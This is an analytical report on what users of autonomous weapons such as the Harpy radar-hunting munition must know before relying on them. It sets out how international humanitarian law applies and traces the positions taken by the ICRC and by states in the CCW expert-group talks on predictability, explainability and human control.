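# Knowledge, trust and control: what users must know about autonomous weapons before they may rely on them

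## What an autonomous weapon is and why its user may not know what it will hit

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Armed forces already use several kinds, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles and munitions that search for radars. States have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and much of the discussion concerns what a commander must understand about the machine, the target and the surroundings before activating the weapon. Some governments and humanitarian organisations want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee. Others hold that existing law, testing and training already deal with the problem. Some critics doubt that a good test record alone could ever justify trust in such a weapon.

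The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The philosopher Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the US Department of Defense uses much the same definition.

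Diplomats prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS) and have added "identify" to the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva, describes such a system as able to "identify, select, and engage a target". A system can meet this description even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, and even if it only damages objects. The extra verb may matter for borderline cases such as landmines. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but a mine that reacts to pressure does not obviously identify anything, and the draft leaves room for excluding certain types of system.

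None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. Wood notes that most autonomous weapons now in service use clear targeting parameters and don't need AI. An anti-tank munition may react to seismic or acoustic signals, and a missile-defence gun mainly to the speed and heading of an approaching object. Some automatic functions also don't make a weapon autonomous. For example, the ICRC's definition excludes a drone that navigates by itself while a person picks its targets.

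### A radar-hunting munition and an aimed shell

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a weapon that can stay in the air for a long time before it strikes. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys enemy radars. According to the defence database Deagel, it circles over the battlefield for hours until it detects a radar signal, then follows the signal to its source. Most other loitering munitions leave more decisions to people. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), the long flight typically gives a human targeter, watching through the munition's cameras, time to decide when and what to strike.

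Suppose a commander wants to silence the air-defence radars in a valley. A scout reports one on a hilltop, and a gun crew fires a shell at it. The shell may land short, the radar may have moved, or a farmer may walk up the track while the shell is in the air. But a person chose the point where the shell should land, and any misses will scatter around it. The crew also knows which object it is firing at and, within narrow limits, when the shell will hit.

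Now suppose that nobody has found the radars and the crew launches a Harpy over the same valley. The munition will attack a transmitter that matches its profile, but which one depends on which radars are switched on and where the munition is at the time. The crew does not know where or when it will strike, and there may be no strike at all if every radar stays silent. The ICRC says more generally that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, what will trigger a strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or whom and what it will affect. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, said these weapons differ from others because ["they fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user"].

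The Harpy is meant to be used by crews who do not know where the target is. IAI advertises on its website that forces can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This is its military appeal, since a crew that already knew the location could use a shell. More training could therefore help the crew judge what the munition might find, but it would not remove this kind of ignorance.

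Users leave the choice of target open to different degrees, and experts disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The American HARM missile also homes on radars. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* takes its definition from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person directs them and they have only a short flight in which to find a target. Wood lists anti-radiation missiles, which include the HARM, among the autonomous weapons that armies have had for decades. How much the user can know about what the weapon will hit depends less on the label than on how long the weapon searches and how large an area it covers. The ICRC (2019) argued in a paper to the Geneva experts that the user's uncertainty grows as the task and surroundings become more complex and as the weapon gets more freedom of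 action in time and space.

The Harpy is a more demanding case than most autonomous weapons in use. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. By contrast, IAI sells the Harpy as "fire and forget".

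### The machine, the area and the consequences

A commander who cannot say which target an autonomous weapon will hit may still know a good deal about how the weapon behaves, what is in the area or what the consequences of the attack will be. A user may be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another.

To understand the Harpy, a user has to know which frequencies and pulse patterns count as a match, what the munition does if the radar goes silent during its dive, and whether a cheap decoy transmitter would draw it off. The ICRC wants users to understand a weapon's sensors, its target profile, the risk of error and malfunction, and how it reacts to tampering or enemy deception. It compares this to what pilots need to know about ordinary guided bombs. A pilot who does not know that a bomb follows a laser beam, for example, cannot judge how a smoke screen will affect it.

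Even if the crew knew everything about the munition, they could not tell from that whether a civilian airfield in the valley runs a radar with a similar signal. The answer depends on the area and can change between launch and strike. Military radars are a fairly easy target in this respect, because they are military by nature and remain so from one hour to the next. The ICRC contrasts them with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because a weapon set to attack such trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* therefore calls for sufficient understanding of both the weapon and the environment of use, and for training in both.

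The consequences of an attack depend on the weapon and the area together, and also on the size of the blast, who is near the radar at the time, and what else relies on it. If the radar also guides civil aircraft, its loss could harm people far from the valley. According to the ICRC, an attacker must consider such indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable.

Knowledge of the area can partly make up for ignorance about the weapon. If a stretch of sea has no civilian traffic, a crew that knows little about the seeker's errors could still be fairly sure of harming no civilians, provided it could count on the munition to stay inside that stretch. Limits on area, duration, target type and number of strikes, which the ICRC favours, help in the same way by reducing the number of outcomes a user has to foresee.

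### Words for knowledge and for trust

In international discussions, the word "transparency" often covers several of these matters. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency. In practice, a weapon can have some of these properties without the others, as the munition shows.

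*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs as intended. If the munition hits a radar of the right type in 95 of 100 trials, it is reliable under the conditions of those trials. *Predictability* is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour and effects in given circumstances, such as over a particular valley in tonight's weather. A seeker that always loses the signal in heavy rain is unreliable in those conditions but predictable. A seeker that fails five times in 100, with no known link to any condition, is fairly reliable, but the crew cannot tell which launches will fail.

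"Predictable" is also used in two different senses. Wood calls predictability the critical value for simple autonomous weapons, and means that a soldier can predict how the weapon will function where he plans to use it. When the ICRC told the Geneva experts in 2019 that the consequences of using autonomous weapons are unpredictable, it meant that the user is uncertain about the target, the time and the place. Both descriptions can be true of the Harpy, because its crew may be certain that it will dive on a matching signal without knowing where the signal will come from.

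*Explainability* is how far someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms its users understand. If the munition compares each signal with a stored list, the explanation for a strike is that the pulse matched an entry. If it uses a neural network trained on thousands of recordings, there may be no explanation that helps the crew. Wood distinguishes two causes of this opacity. Sometimes the program has too many interconnected parts for a person to work through in practice, though they could in principle, and sometimes the method itself, as with deep neural networks, prevents people from following the reasoning.

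*Functional understanding* means knowing what a system does, when it fails and what sets it off, without knowing its internal workings. A crew has it if they know that the munition attacks any transmitter that emits a certain range of signals and loses track of a radar that switches off, even if none of them can read its code. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a more demanding expectation that many people have of AI, that it should do what we expect and for intelligible reasons. Functional understanding can meet the first part of that expectation without meeting the second.

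*Traceability* is how far investigators can afterwards reconstruct a system's data, design history and decisions. After a strike on the wrong transmitter, they would want the signal the munition received, the version of the target list it carried and the launch order. A munition that destroys itself also destroys part of that record unless it has already sent the data back. The Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues that if no one can reconstruct why a system selected a target, no one can properly assess responsibility either.

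*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a thing will perform, whatever one thinks of it. A commander who sends aircraft through the valley behind the Harpy relies on it, even if he doubts it and has nothing better. *Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty, as when he would choose the munition again although he cannot check what it finds. Some philosophers reserve the word for a richer relation between agents, which would exclude munitions. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system and of those who build and test it. It depends on such things as a sound seeker, a target list that no enemy has altered, and a maker who reports failed trials. Users may come to trust a bad munition after three lucky strikes, or stop trusting a good one after one bad night. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. An article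 on the Australian defence website The Forge warns that people tend to over-rely on automation when the stakes are high, so trust is unlikely to become calibrated by itself.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, does not use most of these terms. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They differ in how explicitly they require an attacker to anticipate the effects of an attack.

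| Rule | Articles | What the attacker has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Nothing in so many words, but a user who leaves the selection to a weapon must judge beforehand what could trigger it |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | The effects, at least roughly, since nobody can limit effects without an estimate of them |
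| Proportionality: no attack with excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Expressly, the civilian harm and the military advantage |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | The likely harm when planning; later duties depend more on observation |

Queguiner, a legal scholar, treats distinction as the basic rule from which more concrete obligations follow. The rule is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because of timing. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A shell lands almost immediately, but a crew that launches a munition that searches for hours has to forecast those circumstances.

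An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC gives the example of a user who activates an autonomous weapon against military vehicles without knowing what else might trigger it. A separate rule of customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances.

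The rule of proportionality most plainly requires foresight. Before an attack, the attacker must compare the civilian harm he may expect with the concrete and direct advantage he anticipates. If a force sends several loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that it may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are not linked in this way, each needs its own justification.

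The wider duties of precaution require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Where circumstances permit, he must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. He must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them, so the law does not demand certainty. But a crew cannot act on what it learns after launch if it cannot recall the munition. The ICRC concludes that the rules may then require a weapon that allows intervention, if using one is feasible.

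Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the user activates the weapon, because no person assesses anything after that. It cites the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. On this reading, the user must be satisfied in advance about every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is a heavy burden, and the Protocol does not state it in those terms. The ICRC acknowledges that states hold different views of what existing law implies for autonomous weapons.

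Two of the states concerned, Israel and the United States, are not parties to the Protocol, as a speaker noted at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). Customary law also requires them to take precautions, but states disagree about how closely the customary rule matches Article 57.

### The forum

States argue about these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which non-parties and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Anews reports that the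 group had spent three years on a draft and that the November 2026 conference gave it two more years. The group's main earlier product was eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. They affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, and that states should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. None of the principles specifies what the person who activates the weapon must know about it.

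## The view that a weapon with unforeseeable effects must not be used

Some participants in the Geneva talks take the strict view that anyone who cannot foresee a weapon's effects well enough to judge whether they will be lawful must not use it. The guiding principles leave this question open. The ICRC takes the strict view, and Pakistan and Austria defend versions of it. So do three non-governmental organisations: Human Rights Watch, which documents abuses in war and elsewhere; Article 36, a London group that works on the regulation of weapons; and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

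Supporters of this view want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It wanted all others restricted by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) also lists both bans and restrictions. In a joint appeal of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others. A warship's missile-defence gun would probably be allowed under all of these proposals, because it fires at incoming missiles close to the ship while a person supervises it.

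### From foresight to control

The proponents rarely write their argument out in full, but it has five steps:

1. The law requires people to judge, before an attack, whether its effects will be lawful.
2. People can make that judgement only if they can foresee the effects.
3. To foresee the effects of an autonomous weapon, they must know how the weapon behaves and what it will meet in the place where they use it.
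4. Without that knowledge they control the weapon only in name. They can start it, but they can neither direct it at a lawful target nor limit the harm.
5. To use the weapon in that state of ignorance is therefore unlawful, and a treaty should say so.

Additional Protocol I supports the argument's first step. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. The ICRC accepts that a machine can do technical work, such as comparing a signal with a stored profile, but denies that it can determine whether an object is legally a military objective or whether its own processing is good enough for a lawful attack.

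In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) infer from the same article that its drafters wanted people to exercise judgement over each attack. They worry that states will define "attack" too broadly. If strikes on forty vehicles across a province in a week counted as one attack, a single decision at launch would satisfy the law, although the commander would know almost nothing about most of the strikes. They therefore want human control at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement, and would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next without a human order.

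The second step requires users to foresee a weapon's effects. The ICRC asks that they be able to predict these "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Users do not have to know the particular target, since requiring that would rule out all autonomous weapons. For example, a crew does not need to know which of five radars its munition will hit if all five are lawful targets and nobody lives near them.

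For the third step, Roff and Moyes describe technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes in a particular context. On this view, the user must understand the technology, the context and the outcome sought. That outcome includes what the user wants to avoid, such as a strike on a civilian airfield's radar. They add that the user must activate the weapon while the information about the area is still relevant, so even accurate intelligence from yesterday may be out of date.

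The proponents say that a human decision to launch adds little if the user lacks this knowledge. Roff and Moyes start from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, with no awareness of the situation, has no substantive control. The ICRC compares using a weapon that nobody can understand, predict or explain to blind firing. It is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because the version that strikes may differ from the one the user studied. Members of a complex swarm may together behave in ways that nobody designed, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could direct such a swarm if the only available forecast is a set of probabilities tied to the expected surroundings.

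The ICRC's argument about swarms is missing a premise. The law also lets gunners rely on probabilities when they estimate how far shells will scatter. To distinguish swarms from artillery, the ICRC must also assume that the probabilities for a swarm are unreliable, for example because the enemy can change what the swarm senses. That is plausible for a new swarm in unfamiliar surroundings, but it may not be true of every swarm.

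The ICRC bases the last step on two existing bans. Under the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, it judges a weapon by the normal or expected circumstances of its use. The ban on indiscriminate attacks depends on the circumstances of each attack, so an army might lawfully use a munition over open sea but not in a town. On the ICRC's reading, an attack is unlawful if the crew did not know what could trigger its weapon, even if the weapon happens to hit a military truck.

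The argument is weakest for an opaque weapon in an empty place, such as a desert, where it might do no unlawful harm. The ICRC would still ban a weapon whose design prevents users from understanding its effects. According to Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Human Rights Watch has argued against relying on safe settings because a type of weapon, once it exists, is likely to spread or be misused. This is a reasonable ground for a treaty, but it rests on experience with other weapons and does not follow from the five steps.

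The proponents also differ on how much of their rule is already law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC defends a clause in the draft report that would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC says this clause applies the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United States denies that the law contains any abstract duty to understand a weapon, and Russia finds the draft's terms unclear. Austria relies less on existing law. In the consultation that Varella describes, it linked control to predictability through Article 57(2), but also argued that new technology justifies a new concept and that states are free to create one, as they did for cluster munitions. Pakistan wants a treaty because national measures will differ from country to country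 and other states cannot verify them.

### Pakistan's four conditions

The draft that the Geneva experts discussed in 2026 required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and several delegations objected to some or all of these terms. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Pakistan's delegate defended the terms on 2 September by explaining the purpose of each. He began from another paragraph of the draft, under which people are to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use will comply with the law.

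He said people can make that determination only if the system is predictable, meaning that they can anticipate how it will behave. For the determination to be meaningful, the system must also be reliable, consistently behaving as they anticipated. Suppose the crew of a radar-hunting munition knows which pulses will attract it. They can compare those pulses with the radars in the valley and decide whether to launch. But if some seekers drift out of tune after months in storage, the crew may be relying on a description that no longer fits their munition.

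The draft also requires individual accountability and effective investigations, and the delegate argued that neither is possible after an attack without traceability and explainability. He treated the two properties together, but they serve different purposes. For traceability, a log might show that the munition received a certain pulse and dived on the airfield's radar. To assign responsibility, investigators would also need an explanation of why it did so. A programmer may have entered the wrong frequency, the crew may have chosen the wrong valley, or a neural network may have confused two similar pulses.

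Pakistan's delegate called the four conditions the "load-bearing connection" between the draft's rules on human control and its rules on accountability. The Chair of the talks agreed. When Turkey objected that the law on individual criminal responsibility for such strikes is unsettled, he replied that this was exactly why the draft contained terms such as traceability and predictability. Pakistan had made a related point in a 2025 submission on military AI, warning that black-box systems complicate both validation and accountability.

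On this account a lack of explainability mainly hampers investigators. A crew could foresee what a well-tested munition will do without being able to explain why its network selects one pulse over another. The ICRC asks for more. In its 2021 wording, being able to explain the effects, as well as predict them, is a condition of use. The extra demand is easiest to defend in untested situations. If the crew knows that the seeker relies on the spacing between pulses, they can work out that a civilian radar with the same spacing would attract it, even if no trial included one. For this they need only what Stop Killer Robots, at the same session, called an adequate functional understanding. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a briefing note from February 2025, had listed two main gaps in the draft, one of which was the lack of a clear duty on users to understand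 the system and its potential effects in context.

### Why limits can replace knowledge of the machine

Proponents of this view do not expect users to know everything about a weapon. Stop Killer Robots named two core components of human control: functional understanding, and sufficient limits on the weapon's operation and effects. A calculation with invented figures shows how far such limits can make up for what users don't know about the weapon.

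Suppose an army wants to use an autonomous weapon against military trucks in a district with civilian traffic. In each square kilometre, 2 civilian vehicles come into the sensor's view every hour. The army has run too few trials to say how often the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, and knows only that this false-alarm rate lies between 0.1% and 5%. The expected number of wrongful engagements is then

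civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × false-alarm rate.

| Limits on the operation | Civilian vehicles in view | Wrongful engagements at 0.1% | Wrongful engagements at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² for 30 minutes | 4 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 100 km² for 24 hours | 4,800 | 4.8 | 240 |
| 100 km² for 24 hours, at most 2 engagements | up to 4,800 | at most 2 | at most 2 |

The calculation assumes that traffic is steady and that the weapon watches the whole area and examines each vehicle once. It also assumes that every false alarm leads to a strike, that the false-alarm rate is the same day and night, and that the weapon does not run out of ammunition unless there is a cap. The enemy might use decoys or jamming, which could push the false-alarm rate outside the range.

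The army knows equally little about the machine in every row, and without a cap its worst estimate is always fifty times its best. But this ignorance matters much less in the small operation, where the army should expect one wrongful engagement in every five missions at worst and one in 250 at best. In the large operation, it cannot say whether the weapon will hit about 5 civilian vehicles or 240. Even the lower figure would be hard to justify, and the army can foresee that the weapon will almost certainly strike civilians, so the problem there is no longer a lack of foresight.

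A cap on engagements limits the possible loss. With a cap of two, the army knows that the weapon cannot strike more than two civilian vehicles, whatever the false-alarm rate. But the cap does not make either strike more likely to be lawful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the weapon would produce ten false alarms an hour in the large area. Unless military trucks were common there, it would probably use both strikes on civilians within about a quarter of an hour. A loitering munition that destroys itself when it strikes has a cap of one, but an army that launches a hundred of them loses most of the cap's benefit.

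Limits on the type of target mainly reduce the false-alarm rate. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that detects the signature of a particular military submarine. Restricting use to places without civilians is more effective, because it reduces the expected number of wrongful engagements to zero at any false-alarm rate.

With these limits, the user can know less about the weapon's error rate but must know more about the traffic in the area. If an evacuation sent 400 cars through the small area in that half hour, the estimate would rise from between 0.004 and 0.2 to between 0.4 and 20. A short operation helps partly because the user has to forecast the traffic for only half an hour. The user must also be able to rely on the weapon's boundary, timer and strike counter, although these are usually simpler to test than a system that recognises trucks. Limits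 do not by themselves make an attack lawful. The ICRC regards it as indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles where the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. It might therefore reject even the small operation if the true rate could be as high as 5%.

In the talks that Varella reports, Human Rights Watch argued that a person should exercise control at the time of attack rather than long before, because the user has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a situation that changes quickly. It added that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has to use it. The ICRC answered the same question by saying that users need not physically control the weapon at all times, so long as they control its effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. The two views may differ little in practice for a half-hour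 operation, but they do differ for a munition that searches all day, because by evening a person would still be relying on a judgement made that morning.

### The comparison with artillery and mines

Critics of this view can object that soldiers have long used weapons without knowing whom they would hit. An artillery crew that shells a map reference at night may not know who is sheltering there. Soldiers who lay a minefield do not know who will enter it, or when. The law permits artillery and still permits mines against vehicles, so uncertainty about victims cannot by itself make a weapon unlawful.

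The ICRC claims only a limited difference between autonomous weapons and artillery. It says that autonomous weapons create problems that "do not exist, or do not exist to the same degree" when the user chooses the target, time and place. A gunner can draw a circle around his aim point, wide enough for his likely misses, and consider who might be inside it now. An autonomous weapon can hit the wrong object with perfect accuracy anywhere in its area, so its user has to consider who might be anywhere in that area for as long as the weapon is active.

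This reply does not show that gunners always know more than users of autonomous weapons. Gunners who fire blindly into a town know less about their victims than the crew of a ship's missile-defence gun knows about its targets. But proponents of the view need not defend such firing, since the ICRC's complaint about opaque weapons is that using them resembles firing blindly. The comparison supports one test for both kinds of weapon, which is whether the user can set bounds on the effects and judge what lies within them. Autonomy makes this test harder to pass, but not impossible.

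Mines are a closer comparison, and the ICRC uses them as a precedent for its own case. In 1907, states agreed on rules for sea mines, including requirements that mines become harmless once the user lost control of them. They adopted a protocol on landmines in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996, with duties to fence and monitor minefields and limits on how long mines stay active. In 1997 a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC also points out that bans work best when adopted before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers.

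The United States rejects the comparison for simple mines. In the talks that Varella describes, it argued that contact mines do not identify a target and already have their own rules. That may be a good reason to leave them out of a new treaty, but contact mines and autonomous weapons are still alike in the way that matters here, because the environment triggers them and the user does not choose the victim.

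The history of mines shows that understanding how a weapon works is not enough to foresee its effects. A pressure mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but its users cannot foresee who that will be. States did not ban every weapon with this defect. Mines against vehicles remain lawful within limits, although the people who lay them do not know which vehicles will set them off. The precedent therefore gives good support to the ICRC's proposed restrictions on area, duration and type of target, but less to a ban on opaque systems, because states did not restrict mines for being hard to understand.

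### Whether foresight is enough when the target is a person

The proponents differ most on weapons that target people. A rule based only on foresight would permit such a weapon if the user could reliably predict its effects and those effects were lawful. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a separate ban on these weapons.

Part of the ICRC's case extends the argument from foresight. Unlike a tank or a radar, a soldier can become protected within seconds, by surrendering or falling wounded. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others only as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it. Civilians are also hard to classify, since someone who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to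 help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. A user who activates the weapon in advance cannot know which of these people it will encounter. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. Used on a large scale, it might leave no survivors, and the law forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be none.

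This reasoning would lead a user to reject nearly all current weapons of this kind without any separate ban. But if engineers one day build a weapon that recognises surrender and injury as well as a careful soldier does, a foresight rule would allow it and the ICRC's ban would not. The ICRC would then have to justify the ban by its other reasons. One is ethical. Others, from its August 2026 paper, are that police forces might adopt such weapons, probably in breach of human rights law, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

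Stop Killer Robots gives another reason that does not depend on foresight. At the September 2026 session it called for a ban on systems that target people as part of the response to algorithmic bias, which can reproduce sexism, racism and discrimination against disabled people. A biased weapon may be entirely predictable. If trials showed that a system mistakes people with crutches for armed men at a constant rate, its user could foresee the errors. A requirement of predictability would not exclude such a weapon, although the existing rules might forbid its use.

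Others in the group take intermediate positions. In its February 2025 note, Article 36 said the other main gap in the draft was its weak engagement with anti-personnel systems. The note asked states to consider the problem in more depth but did not call for a complete ban. Pakistan's 2023 proposal does not list the targeting of people among its prohibitions, but it would let permitted weapons target only objects that are military by nature, which would exclude people in practice.

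The experts' 2026 draft omitted both the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, although earlier versions had included the restriction. The ICRC said these omissions significantly weakened the text and proposed wording for both. It still urged states to adopt the draft and begin negotiating a treaty based on it in 2027.

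## The view that existing law, testing and training are enough

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey all object to parts of the draft that the ICRC wants states to adopt. They oppose a separate legal standard for what a user must know or control. None of them disputes that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and most also want states to test the weapons and train their users. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reports that the United States and Russia also oppose any new binding instrument because they think existing laws are enough.

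Supporters of this view argue that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already bind any attacker, whatever weapon he uses. How much these duties require him to know about the weapon depends on the circumstances. A frigate captain far from any shipping lane can fulfil these duties while knowing little about his missile's seeker, but an officer in a crowded town may need to know a great deal about the same seeker. A fixed duty to understand the weapon would require the captain to know more than he needs to and would add nothing to the officer's existing duties. Supporters conclude that states wanting fewer unlawful attacks should improve the weapons, the tests and the training.

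### The American and Israeli objections

The United States and Israel object to the clause that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the US delegate called the clause unclear and said it duplicated another paragraph that requires users to comply with IHL. The delegate said the United States could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not with a new prohibition on something existing rules already prohibit.

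The US delegation took a similar position on the draft's paragraph about understanding weapons. It offered to accept some of the disputed terms if the text explained how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also proposed that states test the weapons so that people can understand their capabilities and limitations and use them lawfully. The United States therefore accepts that knowledge helps users obey the law, but denies that a lack of knowledge is itself a breach.

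The difference would matter if, for example, a crew launched a radar-hunting munition over an empty desert without having read the manual, and the munition destroyed the enemy radar. On the American view, the crew might have disobeyed orders, but they would not have broken the law unless their ignorance kept them from taking a feasible precaution. Under a free-standing duty to understand the weapon, they would have broken the law when they launched it.

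The United States had already made this argument about human control in May 2025. Varella reports that it called "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase in the Chair's drafts, a new term that IHL does not require. States interpret such phrases differently, so a standard based on them would vary with each state's policy. The United States accepted that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with the law, but not the only one.

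Australia agreed that human control is not a separate legal requirement and accepted the phrase as a compromise. The United Kingdom, which also supports the phrase, acknowledged that IHL does not expressly require human control but called it essential for compliance. In 2025, both countries joined the United States and eight others in submitting IHL-based draft articles on autonomous weapons, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

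Israel wants to delete the word "anticipated" from the clause for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate said the word would introduce a new legal standard. He said the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess expected collateral damage from the information reasonably available to them, but does not make the use of a weapon conditional on whether its effects can be anticipated. He added that unexpected things often happen in battle, and that a rule that ignored this would be impossible to implement.

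The United States says the clause adds nothing to existing law, while Israel fears that it creates new obligations. The answer depends on whether the words "as required by IHL" apply to anticipating as well as to limiting. If they apply to both, users must foresee only what the law already expects of them, and the United States is right. If they apply only to limiting, the clause goes beyond existing law, and Israel is right. The ICRC says the clause applies existing bans, so it evidently reads the words as applying to both.

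The ICRC also has a good answer to the complaint about duplication. It reminded the session that the convention's amended protocol on mines restates general rules in Article 3 and then adds specific restrictions in Articles 4 to 7, so states have repeated existing law in this forum before. That precedent does not address Israel's worry, but a clearer sentence could do so without removing the word.

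Israel would accept a requirement that the functions by which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets be sufficiently predictable and reliable. It would not require the weapon's effects to be predictable, because that might suggest more certainty than the law demands. A crew would then need a munition that responds consistently to a matching pulse, but the text would set no separate test for whether they could foresee which transmitter in the valley would send one. Israel would leave that question to the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions.

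### Russia, India and Turkey

Russia objects mainly to the vocabulary. Its delegate said at the September session that the terms predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear in both meaning and application. He offered to work on definitions, but said that without them Russia would find it difficult to accept even a mention of the terms. Russia had made a similar complaint about human control in 2025, calling the Chair's phrase subjective.

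Russia accepts some forms of control. In Varella's account, it listed limits on target type, duration, area and scale, as well as timely intervention, deactivation and testing in real operational environments. Many of these resemble the restrictions the ICRC lists. But Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It also objected to the draft's provision on national mechanisms for investigating violations, calling it an attempt to interfere in internal affairs.

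Ireland replied that the disputed terms are well known and understood across several disciplines. But a legal duty also needs a threshold, and an engineer's definition of predictability does not specify how predictable a weapon must be before anyone may launch it. Although the United Arab Emirates supported the paragraph's aim, it said that explainability, traceability and predictability had no agreed technical or legal definition. Russia's complaint therefore has some merit, but it is a better reason to define the terms than to leave them out.

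India was willing to work on two of the listed terms, "predictable" and "reliable", preferably with a qualifier such as "adequate", but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". It said that the latter two are not IHL terms, that they have no common interpretation, and that nobody knows what they would require of a weapon's designers. In terms of Pakistan's argument, India would keep the conditions that help a commander judge an attack beforehand but resist those that help investigators afterwards.

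Despite its reservation, India supports some record-keeping. In the same speech, it asked states to trace weapons throughout their life cycle so that terrorists could not acquire them. Such records would show who held a munition and when, but not what it did in an attack, which Pakistan wants investigators to be able to trace.

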